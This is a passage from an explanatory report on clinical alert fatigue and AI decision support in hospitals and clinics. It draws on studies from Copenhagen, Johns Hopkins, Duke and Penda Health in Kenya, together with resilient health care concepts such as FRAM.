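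Clinicians may dismiss an alert quickly because they are fatigued or because they recognize it efficiently, and slowly because they are thinking carefully or because the message is confusing. Newton and colleagues regard alert fatigue as a mental state and want researchers to collect clinicians' own accounts alongside the computer logs. Those accounts are incomplete because doctors cannot report alerts they never noticed, and they often felt fine about the ones they dismissed unread. The accounts are better evidence of what causes alert fatigue than of how much responses have worsened.

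In the interviews, the doctors blamed repetition, irrelevance and several alerts arriving at once, on top of pagers, phone calls and WhatsApp messages. They rarely blamed the number of alerts. New doctors also watched their colleagues click through warnings and learned to do the same. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but the habit tended to return.

### Rare emergencies and false alarms

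The chance that an alert is right rather than a false alarm, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the condition is as well as on the warning system's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real cases the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it does not flag.

Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen worked with software that analysed calls as they happened and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, report on 169,049 calls from 2018 and 2019, of which 1,110 concerned an arrest. The software had a sensitivity of 85.0 per cent and a specificity of 97.4 per cent, so

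true alerts = 0.850 × 1,110 ≈ 944

false alerts = 0.026 × 167,939 ≈ 4,370

positive predictive value = 944 / (944 + 4,370) ≈ 17.8%

More than four in five alerts were false. The software wrongly flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest, but there were about 150 such calls for every arrest.

| Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
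|---|---|---|---|
| 97.4% (the software) | 944 | about 4,370 | 17.8% |
| 99% | 944 | about 1,680 | 36% |
| 99.6% (the dispatchers) | 944 | about 670 | 58% |

*Sensitivity held at 85.0 per cent throughout.*

Raising specificity to 99 per cent would double the share of correct alerts, but nearly two in three would still be false. The dispatchers recognised only 77.5 per cent of cardiac arrests, but when they suspected one they were right 55.8 per cent of the time. The software found more arrests than the dispatchers did and raised far more false alarms.

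### Dispatchers who saw the alerts

Blomberg and colleagues then tested whether the alerts helped. Whenever the software suspected an arrest, a program randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. The researchers analysed 654 confirmed arrests after excluding, among others, false alarms and calls where someone had already started resuscitation.

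Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1 per cent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance (P = .15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups.

One reason is that the dispatchers had little room to improve. The analysis included only arrests that the software had detected, which were evidently easier for people to recognise too. Dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5 per cent of them, against 77.5 per cent of arrests overall. Blomberg's team designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 9.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alerts may have helped a little.

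Showing the alert barely changed how quickly dispatchers recognised the arrest. On average, they recognised it 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared. Their high recognition rate does not explain why the alerts didn't make them faster.

Blomberg's team concluded that the dispatchers had not complied, and that more training might have given them confidence in the software. But their distrust may have been reasonable, since a dispatcher who knows that most alerts are false has good reason to keep asking whether the patient is breathing before treating the call as an arrest.

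It is less clear whether discounting the alerts was the best policy. The researchers calculated that following every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra arrest, increasing dispatches by 2.7 per cent. A city with ambulances to spare might well accept that increase, because missing an arrest is much worse than sending an ambulance unnecessarily.

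Alert fatigue is a weaker explanation, and the trial did not measure it. Nobody compared dispatchers' responses to correct alerts early and late in the trial. The 2,581 alerts assigned to be shown over 16 months amount to only about five a day for the entire dispatch centre, which is hardly an overload. However, even a few false alarms can make people distrust a system.

### Sepsis alerts that clinicians answered

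Clinicians sometimes respond to alerts even when most are false. From April 2018 to March 2020, five Johns Hopkins hospitals used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning tool that looks for early signs of sepsis. It flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits. Sepsis was present in 8,033 of the flagged visits, so about 25 per cent of the flags were right, not much better than in Copenhagen. Even so, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89 per cent of the flagged patients, and for 73 per cent within three hours.

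TREWS had a specificity of about 95 per cent, lower than that of the Copenhagen software. Still, a larger share of its alerts were correct, because sepsis was about three times as common among these patients as cardiac arrest was among the callers.

Clinicians sometimes dismiss correct alerts after evaluating them. When they evaluated alerts for patients who had sepsis, they confirmed the diagnosis in 71 per cent of cases. They were more likely to dismiss a correct alert in the evening or at night, or when the patient lacked typical symptoms, which is when a warning might be most useful. The median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter for patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for those whose alert was rejected or went unanswered. Some of that difference probably comes from obvious cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

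Several things may explain the high response rate. Educators met staff before the launch, and the tool displayed its reasoning and prompted clinicians for a specific response that fitted into the electronic record. Clinicians may still have had some alert fatigue, since they were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if there had been many in the previous 24 hours.

An older kind of sepsis alert, based on fixed rules, was less well received at Penn State's hospital in Hershey, Pennsylvania. It popped up whenever a clinician opened the chart of an adult who met its criteria. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) reports that 62.5 per cent of the 80 surveyed trainees who knew about the alert complained of alert fatigue. Of the 67 who found the alert or its companion treatment tool unhelpful, about three quarters said the tools often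 flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis. More than two thirds said the alert was redundant because patients with sepsis already had the right orders. Only 13.7 per cent of the trainees invited replied, and the most irritated were probably the most likely to reply.

### Tools that tired doctors stop opening

Doctors may also stop using software that does not interrupt them. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, October 2026), a report on a *Nature Medicine* study, describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, an advice tool built on several large language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one of which had the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled answers clinically appropriate, yet doctors' share of use fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the study.

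The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28 per cent with each extra hour on shift. If that rate held, a doctor with a two-thirds chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 13 per cent chance eight hours later.

The doctors were choosing whether to ask for advice, and the advice was nearly always good, so this is not alert fatigue, and sending fewer warnings would not restore their use of the tool. Yesil blames exhaustion, which is plausible for the decline within a shift, though a growing queue of patients could have the same effect. Exhaustion is a poor explanation for the decline over four weeks, since doctors go home between shifts. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases were worth the trouble. They were still much more likely to open the tool for radiology consultations.

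Falling use may also explain why the tool saved little time. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) had reported in July the developers' claim that Shaked shortened admissions at Rambam hospital in Haifa by an hour and waits for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. In the trial, patients stayed 4.9 hours with or without the tool. Consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

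### Which warnings to remove

The safest alerts to remove are those that reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Correcting such a fault reduces interruptions without hiding a useful warning from anyone.

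Raising the threshold for an alert is riskier. If the Copenhagen service had reached 99 per cent specificity by letting sensitivity fall from 85 to 75 per cent, about a third of its alerts would have been right, but the software would have missed another 111 cardiac arrests. How many missed cases are worth fewer false alarms depends on what clinicians do with the alerts, because a sensitive system doesn't help patients if everyone ignores it.

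Designers can sort alerts into tiers and interrupt clinicians only for the most urgent ones. This works only if hospitals reserve the top tier for them. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a flu vaccine reminder carried the label "High Priority". Coloring alerts doesn't hold clinicians' attention for long. One doctor Newton's team interviewed said that people stop paying attention to a repeated alert "regardless of whether it's in red or rainbow or purple". The doctors did see some value in having to give a reason for overriding an important warning, because it forced them to skim the warning.

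Machine learning can make alerts more selective. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) describes MedGuard, which raised alerts on only 2.28 per cent of 438,596 prescriptions. Doctors accepted 56.55 per cent of its recommendations, far more than is usual for rule-based software. But some of the accepted changes only added a missing diagnosis to the record, and the study had no comparison group. Newton's team point out that doctors may start accepting highly accurate alerts without thinking, which would replace alert fatigue with automation bias.

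Machine learning can also predict which alerts clinicians will dismiss. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, trained models on nearly three million alerts at Vanderbilt and converted the patterns into readable rules, such as not showing a warning about painkillers in pregnancy on the postpartum ward. They classed 96 of the suggested rules as helpful and calculated that together these would have eliminated 9.3 per cent of all alerts.

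Two alerts accounted for 92 per cent of that reduction. One asked staff to confirm that a patient in transit had reached their bed, and the other concerned incomplete lists of home medicines. Removing them would spare staff many clicks, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would then respond better to the remaining warnings or whether patients would benefit.

The method also has a serious flaw, because the models learn what clinicians do even when it is wrong. One proposed rule would have silenced an alert about suicidal patients for clinicians who logged on under a psychiatric consultation department, because they seldom accepted it. Clinicians who reviewed the rule rejected it, saying that the department had no bearing on whether the alert was appropriate and that the staff might need retraining.

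This kind of review is possible with readable rules, but not with a filter that suppresses alerts automatically. In a test, an earlier model from the same group could have hidden 54.1 per cent of medication alerts, including only 430 that clinicians had accepted. That count excludes hidden alerts that clinicians had wrongly dismissed. Training a model on experts' judgements of which alerts were correct would reduce the danger, but the experts would first have to review many patient records.

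## Resilient health care: fitting AI into everyday clinical work

Researchers in resilient health care study how staff make most care go well while patients, staffing and equipment keep changing. Experiments on wrong advice and ignored alerts concentrate instead on clinicians' mistakes. *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* (Anderson, Ross and colleagues, 2016) defines resilience as the ability of a clinic, ward or hospital to adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance, so that it keeps delivering care in expected and unexpected conditions. The term refers to the organisation, not to how well an individual nurse copes with stress.

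### Borrowed oxygen and corridor meetings

Work-as-imagined is work as designers and managers describe it in protocols, staffing plans and targets, while work-as-done is what staff actually do. Sanford, Lavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding complex work using an extension of the resilience CARE model*, studied the gap between the two on five wards of a London teaching hospital. In 88.5 hours of observation they counted 365 occasions when demand exceeded the ward's capacity, and in 212 of these they saw staff adapt. When a patient needed oxygen for a trip to another department and the ward had no cylinders, the nurse sent the porter to get one from a neighbouring ward. One team met in a corridor because its usual room was out of use.

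*Resilient Health Care* (Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reviews four abilities of a resilient organisation listed by Erik Hollnagel, who helped found cognitive systems engineering. Such an organisation can respond to events, monitor what might become a problem, anticipate what may come later, and learn from experience. In a bad flu season, for example, a hospital might respond by opening extra beds, monitor how many are left, anticipate that staff will fall ill too, and use what it learned to change the next winter's rota.

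Hospitals have traditionally tried to improve safety by counting incidents and removing their causes, an approach known as Safety-I. Safety-II adds the study of ordinary, successful work. Its supporters argue that good and bad outcomes come from the same adjustments staff make to their work. A nurse who postpones a routine check to reach a sicker patient usually does the right thing and occasionally causes harm. An investigator who looks only at the harmful case will find a broken rule, and may not notice that staff have to break it to keep the ward running.

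### One sepsis alert at Duke

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) maps work-as-done. The analyst lists the functions that people and machines perform, and describes each by its input, output, required conditions, resources, controls (such as a protocol) and time limits. The output of one function feeds into others. The analyst then asks how each function varies from day to day, and whether several small variations could combine, or "resonate", to cause a serious problem.

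Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that screens for early signs of sepsis in the emergency department at Duke University Hospital. Their account is detailed enough to sketch part of a FRAM map from it, although they did not use the method.

| Function | What starts it | What else it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
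| Software scores the patient | The hourly update | Current data from the patient's record | A risk score |
| Nurse reads the record | A score above 60% | Time, and skill in judging a patient remotely | A fuller picture of the patient |
| Nurse phones the doctor | The nurse's review | A doctor who is free to talk | A case the doctor can question |
| Doctor decides | The phone call | The doctor's own assessment | A decision to treat or not |
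| Nurse tracks treatment | A decision to treat | Deadlines at three and six hours | Completed treatment steps |

*A partial sketch, based on Sendak and colleagues and Duke Health.*

When a patient's sepsis score rises above 60 per cent, the patient's card turns red on an iPad that a rapid response nurse monitors. Only about one in five patients with such a score has sepsis or will develop it, so the nurse is not passing on a diagnosis. Under the official workflow, the nurse phones the emergency doctor about every red card. In practice, the nurses began reading the patient's record before calling so that they could answer the doctor's questions, a step the design team had not planned. They also had to handle the calls tactfully, because the doctors never saw the app and, in the first weeks, some had not heard of it.

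This unplanned work made the alerts useful. The model produces scores without explanations, but a doctor needs reasons to start treatment, and the nurse could find them in the record. If the doctor decides to treat, the nurse follows the patient until the staff have completed the dozens of required steps. Duke's clinicians had asked for this tracking because they believed most failures in sepsis care happened after somebody had spotted the sepsis.

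The team chose a phone call because an earlier warning system at Duke had relied on pop-ups, which staff mostly dismissed. In *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, Elish (2018) writes that nurses dismissed 63.4 per cent of them, while Sendak and colleagues report that staff cancelled 86 per cent of notifications.

The map also shows where the arrangement could fail. Rapid response nurses have other emergencies. If two patients collapse elsewhere while three cards turn red, the nurse may phone late without having read the records, and a busy doctor may then put off the decision. Together, these small delays could postpone antibiotics for a patient who is getting worse by the hour. A hospital that copied only the software and official workflow would not know to allow time for reading records.

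Sendak and colleagues belonged to the team that built and evaluated Sepsis Watch, although an independently funded anthropologist carried out the interviews and observations. Their trial of its effect on patients was still under way, so they report how staff made the alerts usable but not whether the alerts improved care.

### What a nurse learns at the pump

Few researchers have applied resilient health care to AI directly. The Duke team and the researchers who studied AI in Kenyan clinics used other frameworks. Sujan's group has come closest, but it mostly studied technology that was not yet in use.

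For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), Sujan, White and colleagues interviewed four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators about a hypothetical insulin pump. Nurses currently have to check about 70 pieces of information by hand before starting an insulin infusion. People in all four groups thought AI could reduce errors, because tired or distracted staff miscalculate doses.

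But nurses do more at the bedside than adjust the pump. In the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare*, Sujan describes the check as "finding out how the patient is really feeling", which the patients and staff interviewed considered very important. On a FRAM map, the check would have two outputs, a suitable dose and up-to-date knowledge of the patient's condition. The AI pump can supply only the dose, so a hospital that buys it must decide who will talk to the patient instead, and when. The interviews cannot show whether patients come to harm without these visits, because nobody had used the AI pump.

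Sujan's other project concerned software that helps ambulance call handlers recognise cardiac arrest. The Copenhagen trial had not established why its alerts made so little difference to dispatchers. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022) planned to interview 15 to 20 members of the Welsh Ambulance Service about how such software might change their work. They also planned to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The safety case would have to cover calls in Welsh, and there may be too few of these to train the software well.

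The team does not appear to have published its results. Patient Safety Learning's *Looking at the Safety of AI from a Systems Perspective* (2023) summarises a book chapter in which Sujan uses an ambulance call centre as an example, but the summary contains no findings. The Welsh study is therefore a plan for applying a systems approach to AI, and so far there is no evidence from it that the approach works.

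### A traffic light in Nairobi

Much more evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes and decisions during the visit.

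In an earlier version of the tool, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. The new version runs whenever the clinician finishes an important field in the patient's record. A green tick means the tool has found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician may open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can still reject.

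Penda developed the tool with its clinicians and based many of the design decisions on what it learned about how they worked. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable changing it. Before Penda added the green tick, clinicians sat waiting in case a warning appeared. Early versions also raised red alerts about missing details of the patient's history that clinicians there did not normally record, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

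Some problems appeared only after the launch. Penda staff shadowed clinicians and found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, so they rewrote the code to bring its average response time under three seconds. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so any warning about the prescription came too late.

The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to 57 clinicians. Another 49 worked without it, but the software ran silently during their visits so Korom's team could see which alerts it would have raised. At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, which suggests that clinicians were often missing or ignoring the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they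 ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the others.

Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent and could have been due to chance. The model did not change, so much of the benefit seems to have come from the technical fixes and the coaching.

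The results warrant caution, partly because the physicians often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error. They judged written records, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

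An infant's death in the first month shows how far the work can differ from the plan. The infant had low oxygen levels, and the tool raised several red alerts recommending oxygen. But alerts did not yet appear reliably on clinicians' screens, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

### When clinicians depart from good advice

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, which tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. In the trial, 103 clinical officers, 52 of them with the tool, treated 9,691 enrolled patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

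Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure with AI was 0.77 (95 per cent interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group but the adjusted odds of failure were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for instance, supplied 23 per cent of the AI group and 9 per cent of the control group.

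The interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial did not show that the tool reduces treatment failure. However, Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The records did improve. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The tool cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it appeared to save on antibiotics, but that calculation excludes other running costs.

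A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. They judged the advice fully or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

These totals give a minimum for under-reliance. Of the 716 unjustified responses, at most 82 were to advice that the panel had not rated safe, and in at most 195 the clinician followed the advice fully. So in at least 439 cases (716 − 82 − 195), clinicians departed wholly or partly from advice the panel had rated safe, without a reason it considered good.

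This finding is hard to reconcile with the expectation that clinicians' adjustments keep care safe. If departures from advice usually reflected local knowledge, the panel should have found most of them justified. Some may have been better than they looked to the panel's physicians, who were not in the room. A clinician might have known that a drug was out of stock or that the patient could not afford it. In the earlier study, one clinician complained that the tool advised against injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. But such hidden reasons seem unlikely to account for most of the 716.

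Supporters of resilient health care can fairly reply that they never expected every adjustment to be a good one, but the theory is then less informative because it fits both good and bad responses. The approach is more useful for finding out why staff depart from the plan. Penda recognised that a clinician who left a red alert unresolved might not have seen it, might not have read it, or might have read it and disagreed. The clinician is exercising judgement about the advice only in the last case, and faster software or earlier note-taking can help with the others. A hospital should therefore investigate why clinicians do not follow an AI's advice before it assumes that the clinicians are right.

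### Keeping the ability to take over

Staff can respond to an AI failure only if they can still do the work without the AI. Losing that skill therefore makes care less resilient, even if nobody notices while the AI is working.

The best-known clinical evidence on deskilling comes from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. If the doctors' skill had declined, patients would be worse off whenever the AI was unavailable. But the study was observational, and the rate may instead have fallen because the later patients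 had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier.

The 2025 Kenyan study suggests the opposite. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while it stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among clinicians without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. The clinicians may also have learned to write their notes in ways that avoided red alerts.

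The two tools work differently, which could explain the contrast. The colonoscopy software points to a possible growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor may search less carefully. AI Consult comments after clinicians have entered their own findings or decisions, so they get practice and then feedback. Woods preferred a similar kind of tool in 1985, one that criticises the doctor's own plan.

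The Kenyan clinicians had the tool throughout the study, so the results do not show how well they would manage without it. Penda could find out fairly easily by running the software silently for some of them for a few weeks. If their first attempts still triggered fewer red alerts than those of colleagues who had never used the tool, they had probably learned from it.

### Measuring resilience without hiding bad design

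Critics object that resilience is too vague to measure. Iflaifel and colleagues found 36 studies of resilient health care, most based on interviews and observation, and no agreed way of assessing it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this has slowed the search for evidence that the approach improves care. Deciding what to count is also hard when researchers study success, because thousands of things go right on a ward every day.

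One answer is to measure smaller things, such as individual adaptations. In the study by Sanford and colleagues, two researchers each coded the same quarter of the field notes. After discussing their disagreements and amending the coding, they agreed more than 92 per cent of the time on what counted as a mismatch or an adaptation. So researchers can record adaptations consistently, at least after discussing the difficult cases. But a count of adaptations does not measure safety, because a ward where staff adapt constantly may be resilient or badly run. For AI, more informative measures would be how often staff catch its errors, how quickly they can take over from it, and how well they perform when it is switched off.

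A second objection is that praise for adaptation can excuse bad design. If nurses always manage to borrow an oxygen cylinder, managers may never buy more. Anderson and colleagues similarly note that consistently good results may persuade managers that a unit needs fewer staff. The nurses at Duke could have faced the same problem, since a manager who saw only the official workflow might have thought each alert took no longer than a phone call.

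Sanford and colleagues reply that hospitals should both redesign work so that staff have less to adapt to and help them adapt when they must. For the ward without oxygen, that means buying cylinders. For AI, it means fixing late or irrelevant alerts instead of relying on clinicians to work around them, and giving staff paid time for the checking that remains.
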